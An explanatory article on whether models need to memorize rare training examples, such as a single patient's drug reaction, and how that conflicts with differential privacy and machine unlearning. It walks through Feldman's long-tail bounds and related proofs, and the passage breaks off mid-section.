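# Whether handling rare high-stakes situations requires memorization that conflicts with privacy and unlearning

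## What memorization, privacy and forgetting mean for a trained model

A machine-learning model computes its outputs using parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most of what a model learns is patterns that many examples share, but some of it comes from a single example, which researchers call memorization. Memorization matters for privacy because that example may describe a person, and it may also matter for safety because a dangerous situation may appear only once in the training data.

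Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patient records to warn doctors before they give a drug that could harm the patient. One woman in the data had a life-threatening reaction to a common antibiotic, and no other patient did. If another patient with the same susceptibility arrives years later, whether the model outputs a warning may depend on her record. But the woman may ask the hospital to delete her data and remove its effect on the model.

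Medicine often learns from single cases. Between 1953 and 2013, 462 medicines left the market because of adverse reactions, according to the review *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Case reports, which describe one patient or a few, were part of the evidence for 71% of these withdrawals, and death was among the reasons for 25%. Rare reactions are hard to detect in formal studies. Nayak (2010) notes in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication* that detecting a reaction rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes a study of more than 3,000 people, which is seldom practical.

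### The long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, or groups of similar cases. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, then by camera angle and whether the bird is flying or sitting in foliage. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The rare ones form the long tail. Each contributes little, but together they make up a sizeable share of the data. Diseases follow the same pattern. According to *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*, rare diseases together affect 3.5–5.9% of people worldwide, although some have only one reported case.

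The woman's record is a singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation. Large datasets still contain singletons. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of those examples are singletons.

A singleton is hard to interpret. The woman may represent a small group of people who share her susceptibility, or a clerk may have typed the wrong drug code. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that researchers too often lump valid but atypical examples together with errors. The two are easy to confuse because they look statistically alike during training, as Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out in *SoK*.

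### Three meanings of memorization

Memorization has no settled definition. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions from the literature and find some of them contradictory. The dispute over rare cases and privacy mostly concerns three quantities: label memorization, data memorization and extraction.

Label memorization means that a model gets a training example right only because that example was in the training set. Feldman measures it with a memorization score:

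mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set, and h is the resulting model. The input xᵢ is what the hospital knew about the woman before treatment, and yᵢ is the correct answer, a warning. The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

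Suppose the hospital trains 100 models on all its records, and 95 of them output a warning for the woman. It trains another 100 without her record, and only 10 of those do. Her score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, one possible threshold Feldman suggests for calling a label memorized.

That score concerns the woman herself, whose outcome the doctors already know. For the next patient the relevant number is influence, which is how much one training example changes the probability that the model is right on another case. The calculation is the same with a different case in the test:

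| Case given to the model | Probability of a correct output with her record | Without her record | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman herself | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 (memorization score) |
| The next patient with her susceptibility | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 (influence) |
| A patient with a common allergy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 (influence) |

A high memorization score does not prove that memorizing a record was useful, because a mistyped record could score as high as hers and memorizing it would help nobody.

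Data memorization is the information, in bits, that a model holds about its training examples, whether or not that information helps with any prediction. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, imagine an observer who already knows the underlying distribution P, meaning everything there is to know about such patients in general. They then ask how much the model M reduces that observer's uncertainty about the particular dataset X:

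I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. The result is excess memorization, the part of data memorization that goes beyond the information the model needs about the distribution. Say the woman's record has 200 yes/no entries, each as unpredictable as a coin flip, and 12 of them mark the susceptibility. A model that stores the whole record holds 200 bits about her. The observer could have supplied the 12 relevant entries without the model, so the excess is the other 188 bits, which record details such as an old fracture, the ward she stayed in and the district she lives in.

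*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates these bits for language models by compression. It measures how much shorter a text's code becomes when the trained model is available, beyond the reduction that a reference model of the general distribution already allows. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 450 kilobytes, enough for about 18,000 patient records of 200 bits each.

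Extraction means getting a model to output text or images from its training data. One definition in the survey by Wei and colleagues counts a string as memorized if a prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in at most k training examples. This limit excludes a city's postal code, which appears in thousands of documents, but includes a private telephone number that appears in only one. Producing a string is weak evidence by itself that the model memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the correct sum of two numbers without having seen that sum.

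A model can show label memorization even when it contains nothing to extract. Suppose the hospital's model keeps only one rule from the woman's record, which is to warn against the antibiotic if two particular blood markers are both high. Without her record, the model would not have this rule, so her score is still 0.85. But the model can output only "warn" or "do not warn", and its parameters contain neither her district nor her old fracture. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) note more generally, in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, that label memorization does not always require memorizing the data point itself.

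The example is optimistic, because a training procedure with only one patient to learn from has no obvious way to tell which 12 of 200 entries matter, and it may keep the rest too. Even with nothing to extract, somebody who already knows the woman's blood markers could query the model and guess from the warning that a patient like her was in the data. Brown and colleagues caution, however, that a proof that a model holds information about a record does not show that an attacker with realistic computing power can recover it.

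In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes, on the public hospital records it was trained on. They gave it a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure code that occurs only once in those records, then measured how likely it was to generate a stigmatized diagnosis. Two codes gave worrying results, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode. Both codes strongly suggest the sensitive diagnosis by their meaning, so ordinary medical inference, rather than memorization, could explain much of the result. The model also generated rare codes less often than they occur in the data, which may help protect unusual patients' privacy but is a bad sign for anyone relying on the model in an unusual case.

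### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, apply to neural networks, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible outcomes,

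Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below one divided by the number of records, which is 1 in 100,000 for the hospital.

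This guarantee limits the memorization score. Without the woman's record, the trained model outputs a warning for her with probability 0.10. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, her record can raise that probability to about 0.27 at most, so her score cannot exceed 0.17. The same limit applies to the next patient, whose chance of a warning was 0.70 in the table. A score of 0.85 would require an ε of at least 2.9, because the probability of no warning would have to fall from 0.90 to 0.05, a factor of 18, and ln 18 is about 2.9. No training procedure that meets the guarantee can avoid this limit as long as her record is the only source of the warning.

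The definition protects records and not people. If the woman's five hospital visits are five separate records, her protection is weaker than ε suggests.

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, ordinary SGD picks a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters by a small multiple of the average gradient. DP-SGD caps the size of each gradient before averaging and adds random noise.

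As an example, a batch has 1,000 records, the cap is 1 and the noise scale is 4. The model predicts the woman's record badly, so her gradient has length 8, and the procedure shrinks it to length 1. An ordinary record's gradient of length 0.5 stays unchanged. The procedure sums the capped gradients, adds a random number with standard deviation 4 to each parameter's total, divides by 1,000 and takes the step. If 500 gradients of length 0.5 point in the same direction, they add up to 250, which is far larger than the noise. The woman's record contributes at most 1, which is small compared with the noise's standard deviation of 4.

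Repeated training on her record does not make its effect stand out from the noise. Over 10,000 such steps, the record would appear in about 100 batches and push the model by at most 100 in total, while the noise in any one direction would build up to a standard deviation of 400. Abadi and colleagues calculate ε ≈ 1.26 for exactly these settings (batches of 1% of the data, noise scale 4, 10,000 steps, δ of 1 in 100,000), where an older way of adding up the privacy loss gave 9.34. At ε ≈ 1.26, the chance of a warning for the woman could reach about 0.35. The noise often lowers overall accuracy too, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes results as highly sensitive to the cap, the noise, the learning rate and the batch size.

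### Unlearning

DP limits every record's effect in advance, while unlearning changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples, the forget set, had never been in its training set. The unlearned model is compared with one that the hospital retrains from scratch on the remaining data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a paper on a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, defines unlearning with the same two parameters as DP, ε and δ. When both are very small, the unlearned models and the retrained ones are nearly indistinguishable. For neural networks, the only known way to make the match exact is to retrain all or part of the model, which can take too much computation if the model is large or requests come often. Most methods therefore aim for an approximate match.

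A successfully unlearned model may still be right about the forgotten patient, because unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set (*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, 2026). If a patient with a common allergy asks for deletion, the model still learns about that allergy from other records, so nothing needs to change. But models trained without the woman's record warn in only 10% of runs, so unlearning it has to lower her probability of a warning from 0.95 to 0.10, a drop equal to her memorization score. The next patient's probability also falls, from 0.70 to 0.10.

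*Position* (2026) argues that changing a model's outputs is not enough to meet this definition. A filter that blocks questions about the woman but leaves the parameters unchanged would hide her record's effect without removing it. Removal is easy in some models, such as a nearest-neighbour model, which keeps its training examples and answers by finding the stored cases most similar to the new one. The hospital could delete her entry from such a model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) observes that the result is indistinguishable from a model that never had the entry. It therefore also has no more basis for warning the next patient than if her entry had never been stored.

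### When a rare case is also high-stakes

A rare high-stakes situation is one that seldom occurs and in which an error does far more harm than usual. Many rare cases are not high-stakes. An unusual but mild rash belongs to the long tail, as the woman's reaction does, but a model that misses it does little damage.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to such cases because it counts every error equally. If the woman's reaction occurs in 1 of 100,000 patients, a model that always misses it loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. A test on 10,000 patients would contain no such case about nine times out of ten, so the hospital would probably not see the failure. When errors are weighted by harm, the rare failure can matter more than all the common ones. Suppose the model makes minor errors on 2% of patients, each doing one unit of harm, and a missed reaction does 10,000 units. Per 100,000 patients,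 the minor errors do 2,000 units of harm in total, and the single missed reaction does five times as much.

*The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* covers 3,728 rare diseases. Of these, 3,135 affect at most one person in a million, and together they account for less than 1% of the country's rare-disease patients. A diagnostic model could fail on all 3,135 and still be right for more than 99% of rare-disease patients there.

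### Four views of the conflict

Researchers and developers could give the hospital four different answers about whether it can keep the warning and still honour the woman's privacy:

- The conflict is unavoidable, because on long-tailed data a model can come close to the best possible accuracy only by memorizing singletons, as Feldman proved for a formal model of such data.
- More data and public pretraining shrink the conflict, since a model that has learned from other patients with the reaction, or from published medicine, depends less on any one record.
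- The hospital can keep rare information in a store outside the model's parameters, such as a searchable database, and delete an entry when a patient asks.
- Safe conduct in an emergency does not rest on remembered examples, because a model can follow a general rule such as handing any unfamiliar case to a doctor.

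## The case that rare examples must be memorized

The best classifiers fit nearly all the exceptions in their training data. Feldman notes that image and text models typically get 95–100% of their training examples right even when they get only 50–80% of new cases right. The same training methods can fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after researchers assign its labels at random. In textbook theory, such memorization is overfitting, and the usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes complexity so that the model keeps shared patterns and drops exceptions.

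Feldman argues that a learner (any procedure that turns training data into a model) benefits from fitting exceptions because some of them are useful and it cannot distinguish those from the rest.

### A singleton with two possible origins

A learning algorithm trained on n examples has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is. A singleton (the only training example from its subpopulation) may come from a subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n, in which case fitting it improves accuracy by about 1/n. It may also come from a subpopulation so rare that no similar case will appear again, and then fitting it gains nothing.

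Feldman illustrates this with a mixture that has only two frequencies, 1/n and 1/n². For a hospital with 100,000 records, the numbers work out as follows:

| Subpopulations | How many exist | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Future patients these singletons cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 18,400 | 18.4% |
| Negligible | 5 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 50,000 | 0.0005% |

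The hospital should expect about 68,400 singletons, of which 27% are worth fitting. The records don't show which ones, because each of these patients is the only example of their kind. In this model, the best policy is to fit everything, since ignoring all singletons would lose usable information about 18.4% of future patients, while fitting the 50,000 records that will almost never help does not reduce accuracy.

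Drug safety has a similar problem. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, describe earlier research that followed up 63 published case reports of suspected drug reactions. Almost six years after publication, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies had supported only three. Some of the others probably describe real dangers, but a doctor who reads one cannot tell whether it does.

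### The bound

In the simplest version of Feldman's model, each subpopulation is a single item, so the model's answer on a training example is also its answer on every future case of that kind. Each of N items gets a frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A separate random process sets the correct labels, so a label gives no hint about how common its item is. For any learner A, Feldman proves that

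err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that A gets wrong]

Here err(A) is the expected error on new cases, opt is the lowest expected error that any learner could reach with the same amount of data, and E is an average over possible datasets. The cost of each unfitted singleton is

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of an item and the averages run over the possible frequencies.

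The formula applies Bayes' rule. An item with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the possible values of α, each weighted by this probability, gives the expected frequency of an item that has appeared once, and the factor n cancels. So τ₁ is the share of future cases that the learner should expect to come from a singleton's subpopulation. In the hospital above, a singleton has a 27% chance of coming from a subpopulation that makes up 1 in 100,000 patients, and otherwise comes from one that includes almost no patients, so τ₁ is about 0.27/100,000, or 1 in 370,000.

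The proof divides a learner's error between items in the training data and items outside it. For an item in the data, the expected error is the probability that the model gets it wrong times the item's expected frequency given how often it appeared. The best learner reduces this part to zero by repeating the labels it has seen. For an item outside the data, it can only guess the most probable label. Each singleton a learner gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to the minimum error, both for each individual dataset and on average. The full theorem has similar terms for items that appear twice, three times and so on.

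Feldman shows that whether τ₁ matters depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, not just on the number of singletons. Suppose half of a hospital's 100,000 patients have conditions that each affect at least 27 in 100,000 people, and the other half have conditions that each affect fewer than 1 in 20 billion. About half the records are singletons, but their conditions are so rare that ignoring all of them would raise the error by at most 0.001 percentage points. No condition in this example has a frequency near 1 in 100,000, and the argument for memorization holds only if the tail has no such gap.

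### What singletons are worth under Zipf's law

Zipf's law gives a tail of that kind. In Feldman's illustration with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible items, 17% of the examples (8,500) are singletons. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so the learner should expect each singleton's item to make up about 1 in 106,000 future cases, and all the singletons' items together to make up about 8% (0.17 × 0.47).

With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons is wrong nine times out of ten. It loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy, which raises its error from the minimum possible of about 15% to about 22%. With only two labels, guessing is right half the time and adds 4 points to a minimum error of 8.5%.

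Even the best learner does badly here because many items never appear in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the probability of meeting something new is estimated as the fraction of examples that appeared exactly once. That fraction is 17% in this example, and guessing among ten labels is wrong in nine tenths of those cases, which gives the 15% error rate.

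### From fitting to memorizing

A model may get a singleton right without memorizing it, if other data point to the same answer. The two ideas are connected by a simple identity:

Pr[wrong on example i] = Pr[wrong on example i when trained without it] − memorization score of i

For the woman with the antibiotic reaction, the model's probability of error is 0.90 without her record. Her memorization score is 0.85, so the probability falls to 0.05 when her record is included. If an example has ten equally likely labels and nothing else in the data helps predict the right one, the model errs with probability 0.9 without that example, so it can reach zero error only with a memorization score of 0.9.

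It follows that any method that caps the memorization score also costs accuracy on such data. Regularization and model compression can impose a cap, and differential privacy always does. Feldman calculates the cost of a cap of 0.5 in three problems with ten labels and Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
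| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The loss is larger when each subpopulation has fewer examples, so the same cap can affect groups of people unequally. In a hypothetical hospital with 50,000 records from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority, where each group has 5,000 conditions of its own, the majority would lose 1.5 points and the minority 3.5 under the same cap.

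### Why some wrong labels must be fitted too

Clerks sometimes record the wrong label, so a learner that fits every singleton also fits the mislabeled ones. Feldman shows that fitting them all can still be the best policy. The result depends on the margin κ, the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Each unfitted singleton then adds κ · τ₁ to the expected error.

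Suppose clerks enter the wrong outcome in 10% of singleton records, and the only possible labels are "warn" and "do not warn". A recorded label is right with probability 0.9 and the alternative with probability 0.1, so κ is 0.8. A learner that relies on the labels in 100 such records will be right on about 90 of them. It cannot identify the ten or so wrong labels, and ignoring all 100 would also discard the correct ones.

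When the same mistake appears in a record about a common allergy, thousands of other records show the correct answer, so fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and may do harm. Feldman's claim about errors therefore covers only those in rare records with no similar records in the data.

This result is awkward for privacy because a model with close to the best possible accuracy has to memorize many patients' records that will never help anyone, either because no future patient will have the same condition or because the record is wrong. A hospital could not justify memorizing these records by the benefit to other patients.

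### Extending the result to realistic data

No two patients are identical, so a model's answer on the woman's exact record has no direct effect on anyone else. A programmer could change any good model's output only on its training records. The altered model would fit none of its training data but would be just as accurate on new patients. The bound can hold for realistic data only if the model's answer on a training example is tied to its answers on similar cases.

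Feldman calls this tie subpopulation coupling and measures it with a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. The model's answer probabilities on a singleton must differ by at most 1 − λ₁ from those on a random case from the same subpopulation. The hospital's model has a 0.95 probability of outputting a warning for the woman and a 0.70 probability of outputting one for the next patient with her susceptibility. The difference is 0.25, so λ₁ is 0.75. Each unfitted singleton then adds λ₁ · τ₁ to the error, or three quarters of the original amount.

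The strength of the coupling depends on the learner and the data. A nearest-neighbour model has λ₁ = 1 if every patient resembles the others in the same subpopulation more than anyone outside it. For linear classifiers, Feldman proves strong coupling when the data have very many dimensions and the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In the worked example, on the order of n² dimensions are enough, which means billions for 50,000 examples. There is no proof for neural networks, but Feldman argues that they probably show coupling because their last layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour and linear models. Experiments in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) support this for images.

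Other formal models lead to similar conclusions, so the result does not depend on one set of assumptions. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) model each subpopulation as a bell-shaped cloud of points. On such data, a nonlinear classifier that can memorize reaches a lower error than any linear classifier can, and the gap narrows as the tail gets shorter. *Memorize to Generalize* (2022) studies high-dimensional linear regression with no long tail. If the label noise has a small variance σ², the best predictions require a training error on the order of σ⁴, which is far below the noise variance (on the order of 0.0001 for a variance of 0.01).

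Memorized singletons may be more useful than τ₁ suggests. Feldman counts only their benefit to their own subpopulation, but Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that a model can combine them. They prove for a linear model that features seen once each in training can support correct predictions on examples that contain several of them together. They also trained networks to add the values of three images, including some handwritten characters that each appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately and had memorized the training data could handle new sums with two such characters. Networks with strong regularization did much worse, as did those that processed all three images as one. By analogy, a hospital's model might handle a patient with two rare susceptibilities after seeing each in a different person,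 though adding small images is very different from medicine.

### Weighting errors by harm

Feldman's theorem weights every error equally. Feldman does not give a version for high-stakes cases, but one can be derived by weighting errors by the harm they do. Suppose an error on a certain kind of case does c times the usual harm, and c does not depend on how frequent the case is. The expected harm from an unfitted singleton is then c · τ₁, where τ₁ is the singleton's expected frequency.

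In the Zipf example, one ordinary unfitted singleton adds 0.47/50,000, or about 0.00094 percentage points, to the error. An unfitted singleton with c = 1,000 does as much harm as a rise of about 0.94 percentage points in ordinary error. If 1% of the 8,500 singletons were this dangerous, getting all 85 wrong would do as much harm as additional ordinary errors on 80% of all cases. This is the strongest form of the argument that safety requires memorization, because the model's performance on a handful of records would matter more than its performance on everything else.

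A record of a life-threatening reaction usually shows that the reaction was life-threatening, so the hospital can often tell which singletons are high-stakes. If it accepted the loss in ordinary accuracy, it could let the model memorize those 85 people's records and cap the memorization scores of the other 8,415. Far fewer people would lose privacy, but they would include patients with unusual and serious medical histories, who may have the most reason to want it.

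The assumption that c does not depend on frequency is doubtful. Drugs that often cause severe reactions tend to leave the market, so the severe reactions that remain may be rarer than the mild ones. The least frequent items in the Zipf example have a frequency of about 0.09/n. If all the dangerous singletons were among these items, each would account for about 0.18 points instead of 0.94.

The calculation also assumes that a model without the record gives the harmful answer. This is true of the hospital's model, which seldom outputs a warning without the woman's record. But a model that refers unfamiliar patients to a doctor could avoid the harm without fitting her record.

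### Can the model infer the label from other data?

Feldman's conclusion about memorization depends on some labels being unpredictable from the rest of the data. Labels can be unpredictable because they follow no simple pattern, or because a pattern exists but finding it would take too much computation.

Some facts clearly fit the assumption. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of birthdays. Einstein's appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only in an obituary, and nothing else in the training data would reveal it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contrasts such arbitrary facts with systematic ones like arithmetic, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen.

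A drug reaction lies somewhere in between. The woman's reaction is less arbitrary than a birthday because it has a cause in her body chemistry, and a model might find that cause from related drugs or from patients with similar blood markers. If other records raised the probability of a warning from 0.10 to 0.60, the model would need a memorization score of only 0.35 to reach 0.95. But some reactions are too poorly understood to be inferred this way.

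Rarity is an imperfect guide to what a model must memorize. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that long-tailed data is defined by atypicality, not just frequency. Its example is the handwritten digit 3, which is common, but which some people write so strangely that a model can recognize their versions only by memorizing them. Similarly, a model may need to memorize a patient with an odd form of a common disease, but may not need to memorize one with a rare disease that has clear textbook symptoms.

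The amount of data matters as well. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra random label and trained a small added layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The layer can succeed only if those features identify individual images. They then penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded, which reduced memorization.

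On the full ImageNet set of about 1.3 million images, this penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain, which seems to conflict with Feldman's theory, appeared only when the network trained on a large part of the set. On the much smaller CIFAR-100, the same penalty reduced accuracy. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the network could no longer correctly predict the classes with few examples. When Becker and colleagues added wrong labels to the ordinary ImageNet data, suppressing memorization helped substantially, which fits the theory if most of the wrong labels were among many correct ones.

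The 1.5-point gain is also weaker evidence against memorization than it seems. The penalty acted on the last layer, and Becker and colleagues found that memorization increased in earlier layers. When they suppressed memorization in every layer, test accuracy did not improve.

### What if the learner knows the frequencies?

A learner needs to fit useless singletons only because it doesn't know how common they are. Feldman points out that a learner that knew the frequencies could skip the negligibly rare ones. In the two-frequency hospital, it could ignore 50,000 of the 68,400 singletons and lose only 0.0005 points of accuracy. Even if errors on them did 1,000 times the usual harm, the loss would equal half a point of ordinary error.

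The learner can avoid less memorization under Zipf's law, where no sharp line separates useful items from useless ones. Based on the same frequencies, items rarer than 1 in 250,000 make up about 37% of the singletons. Skipping them would lose about 0.8 of the 7 points gained by fitting all the singletons. The learner would still have to fit the other 63% to keep most of the benefit.

Disease registries and drug-safety databases give hospitals some outside information about how often diseases and drug reactions occur, but this is least likely to help with a new reaction. For example, a hospital with one patient like those in the 52 case reports that nobody had evaluated in detail could not look up how many others to expect.

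### How much does "close to optimal" demand?

The theorem compares a learner with the best possible one on the same data, so a model that doesn't memorize may still be good. In Feldman's problem with 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, capping the memorization score at 0.5 raises the error from 1.8% to at least 3.3%, and many users would accept a 3.3% error rate.

This is less reassuring for rare high-stakes situations, because in the calculation all of the added error falls on subpopulations with a single training example.

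Yet even the optimal learner is a poor standard for safety. In the Zipf example, memorizing every item that appeared only once in training helps with 8% of future cases, while 17% come from items that never appeared in training. If dangerous cases are spread evenly over the tail, the learner must guess on about twice as many of them as perfect memorization helps with.

### Collecting more examples when the danger is known

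Feldman's model takes the dataset as given, but developers who know which situations are dangerous can look for more examples of them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, a self-driving car company, searched logs of 6.4 million miles of driving for scenes such as construction zones, animals on the road and cars cutting in. Automated rules and a language model that can process images selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, so the final scenes make up about 0.03% of ordinary driving. The published dataset has 4,021 of them.

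A hospital could try the same for the antibiotic reaction. If the reaction affects 1 in 100,000 patients, finding 20 cases would take records from about 2 million patients, which is feasible for a national health service but not for one hospital. The woman's record would then no longer be the only example, and the model could learn the pattern without depending on it.

Such a search works only for dangers that somebody can describe. Waymo's developers knew to look for animals on the road, but nobody would search millions of records for a reaction that no doctor had yet noticed. The first case has to come from a patient's record, but that record may be needed only to start the search. Once doctors have recognized the reaction and found other patients who had it, the model can learn from those patients' cases.

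## The case that memorizing rare examples exposes private data

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, and the hospital's model could memorize the label of the woman with the antibiotic reaction without storing her old fracture or her district. If every model could do this, memorizing her label would do little harm to her privacy.

Establishing a serious conflict also requires showing that a model cannot keep the useful part of a rare record without keeping the rest. Brown and colleagues proved versions of this for two artificial tasks, one meant to resemble image labelling and the other language modelling.

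### Why a learner cannot discard the irrelevant details

In the cluster task, every example is a string of d bits, and its label is the subpopulation it comes from. Each subpopulation has a small random set of fixed positions, where all its members have the same values. The other positions are set by coin flips. The model receives a new string and must predict its subpopulation.

A learner with several examples from one subpopulation could find the fixed positions by checking where the strings agree, but with only one example it can't tell fixed bits from random ones. The best it can do is measure how similar the new string is to each stored string as a whole.

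Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and about 17% of the positions are fixed. Two strings from the same subpopulation agree at about 585 positions on average, while unrelated strings agree at about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. The gap is more than five standard deviations, so a model that stores 500 complete strings can reliably find the right match. If it stores only 100 positions of each string, the averages fall to 58.5 and 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and about 22 of the 499 wrong strings will match as well as the right one typically does.

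Better compression does not avoid the problem. Brown and colleagues show that if a dataset has about as many subpopulations as examples, any learner with near-minimal error has excess memorization proportional to n · d bits, the size of the whole dataset. They prove that the model for this task must hold a constant fraction of the singletons' bits. Their method cannot prove a fraction above 72%, but they conjecture that the true fraction is close to 100%.

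For the next-symbol task, they do prove a figure close to 100%. Each subpopulation in this task has a reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's identifier, a prefix of its reference string with random length, and the next bit as the label. The model later receives another prefix, usually of a different length, and must output the bit that follows.

If the new beginning is shorter than the stored one, the stored one contains the answer. But any length may come up, so every bit that the learner discards could be the one it needs. Without noise in the data, a learner whose error on singletons is e above the minimum must hold at least this many bits about each singleton on average:

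(d + 1)/2 · (1 − h(2e))

Here (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example, including its label, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes/no event with probability p. For d = 1,000 and an error 1 percentage point above the minimum, the result is 430 bits, out of an average example length of about 500 bits.

Without noise, all of these bits are relevant, because they belong to the reference string that future cases will follow. Noise adds irrelevant information by flipping some of them. If it flips 10%, about 235 of the 500 bits of information are about which bits were flipped, and a model close to the minimum error has to hold nearly all of that too. Similarly, a language model might reproduce a spelling mistake from a rare document because no other document contains the correct spelling.

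No model with meaningful differential privacy can do this. If the records are independent and δ is negligible, a model trained with privacy budget ε can hold at most about 1.44ε bits per record on average, which is 11.5 bits even at the weak setting of ε = 8. Brown and colleagues point out that the peculiar details of unusual examples, which an accurate model must memorize here, are also the most likely to be sensitive.

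### Do real records fit the proof?

The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, so nothing learned from one helps with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker results to hold without this assumption if examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner cannot tell which is which.

That condition matters a great deal for the hospital because only 12 of the 200 entries in the woman's record mark her susceptibility. Another patient with the same susceptibility would match her on 106 entries on average, and an unrelated patient on 100, with a standard deviation of 7. If the model relied on overall similarity and gave false warnings to 10% of other patients, it would identify only about a third of the patients who share her susceptibility. To reach the 70% assumed earlier, it would have to learn from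 other data which blood markers matter, and then it would not need the fracture or the district.

So the proofs are most convincing for records whose useful signal is spread thinly over many details, and less convincing for a reaction that a few recognizable markers predict.

### Recovering the records by attack

Brown and colleagues also attacked trained models to see how much of a singleton they could recover. They generated 500 strings of 1,000 bits from the cluster task and trained logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer on them. The attacker knew a singleton's label and could query the model's output probabilities, but could not see the model's parameters.

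One attack started with a random string and, at each position in turn, kept whichever value gave the target label the higher probability. The other tested each position in many random strings and took a majority vote. Guessing would recover 50% of the bits.

| Model | Error on new cases from singleton subpopulations | Bits recovered, position by position | Bits recovered, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
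| Logistic regression | 2.7% | 100% | 66.9% |
| Neural network | 6.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |

In one training run of the neural network, the attack recovered almost 90% of the bits after about 750 steps. At that point the network still misclassified nearly all new cases from subpopulations with only one training example. Stopping training then would have exposed most of the data and left the network inaccurate on these cases.

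However, these models were easy targets because each singleton had its own label. One of the model's outputs therefore depended mainly on that one record, and the attacker could search for the string that maximized that output. The hospital's model has a single warning output for all patients, so maximizing it would not necessarily reveal the woman's record.

### How memorization falls with more examples

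Feldman and colleagues extended the theory to yes/no tasks and to subpopulations with more than one example. Their model has to decide whether a case belongs to a particular cluster or to the general background. They write excess memorization as a difference:

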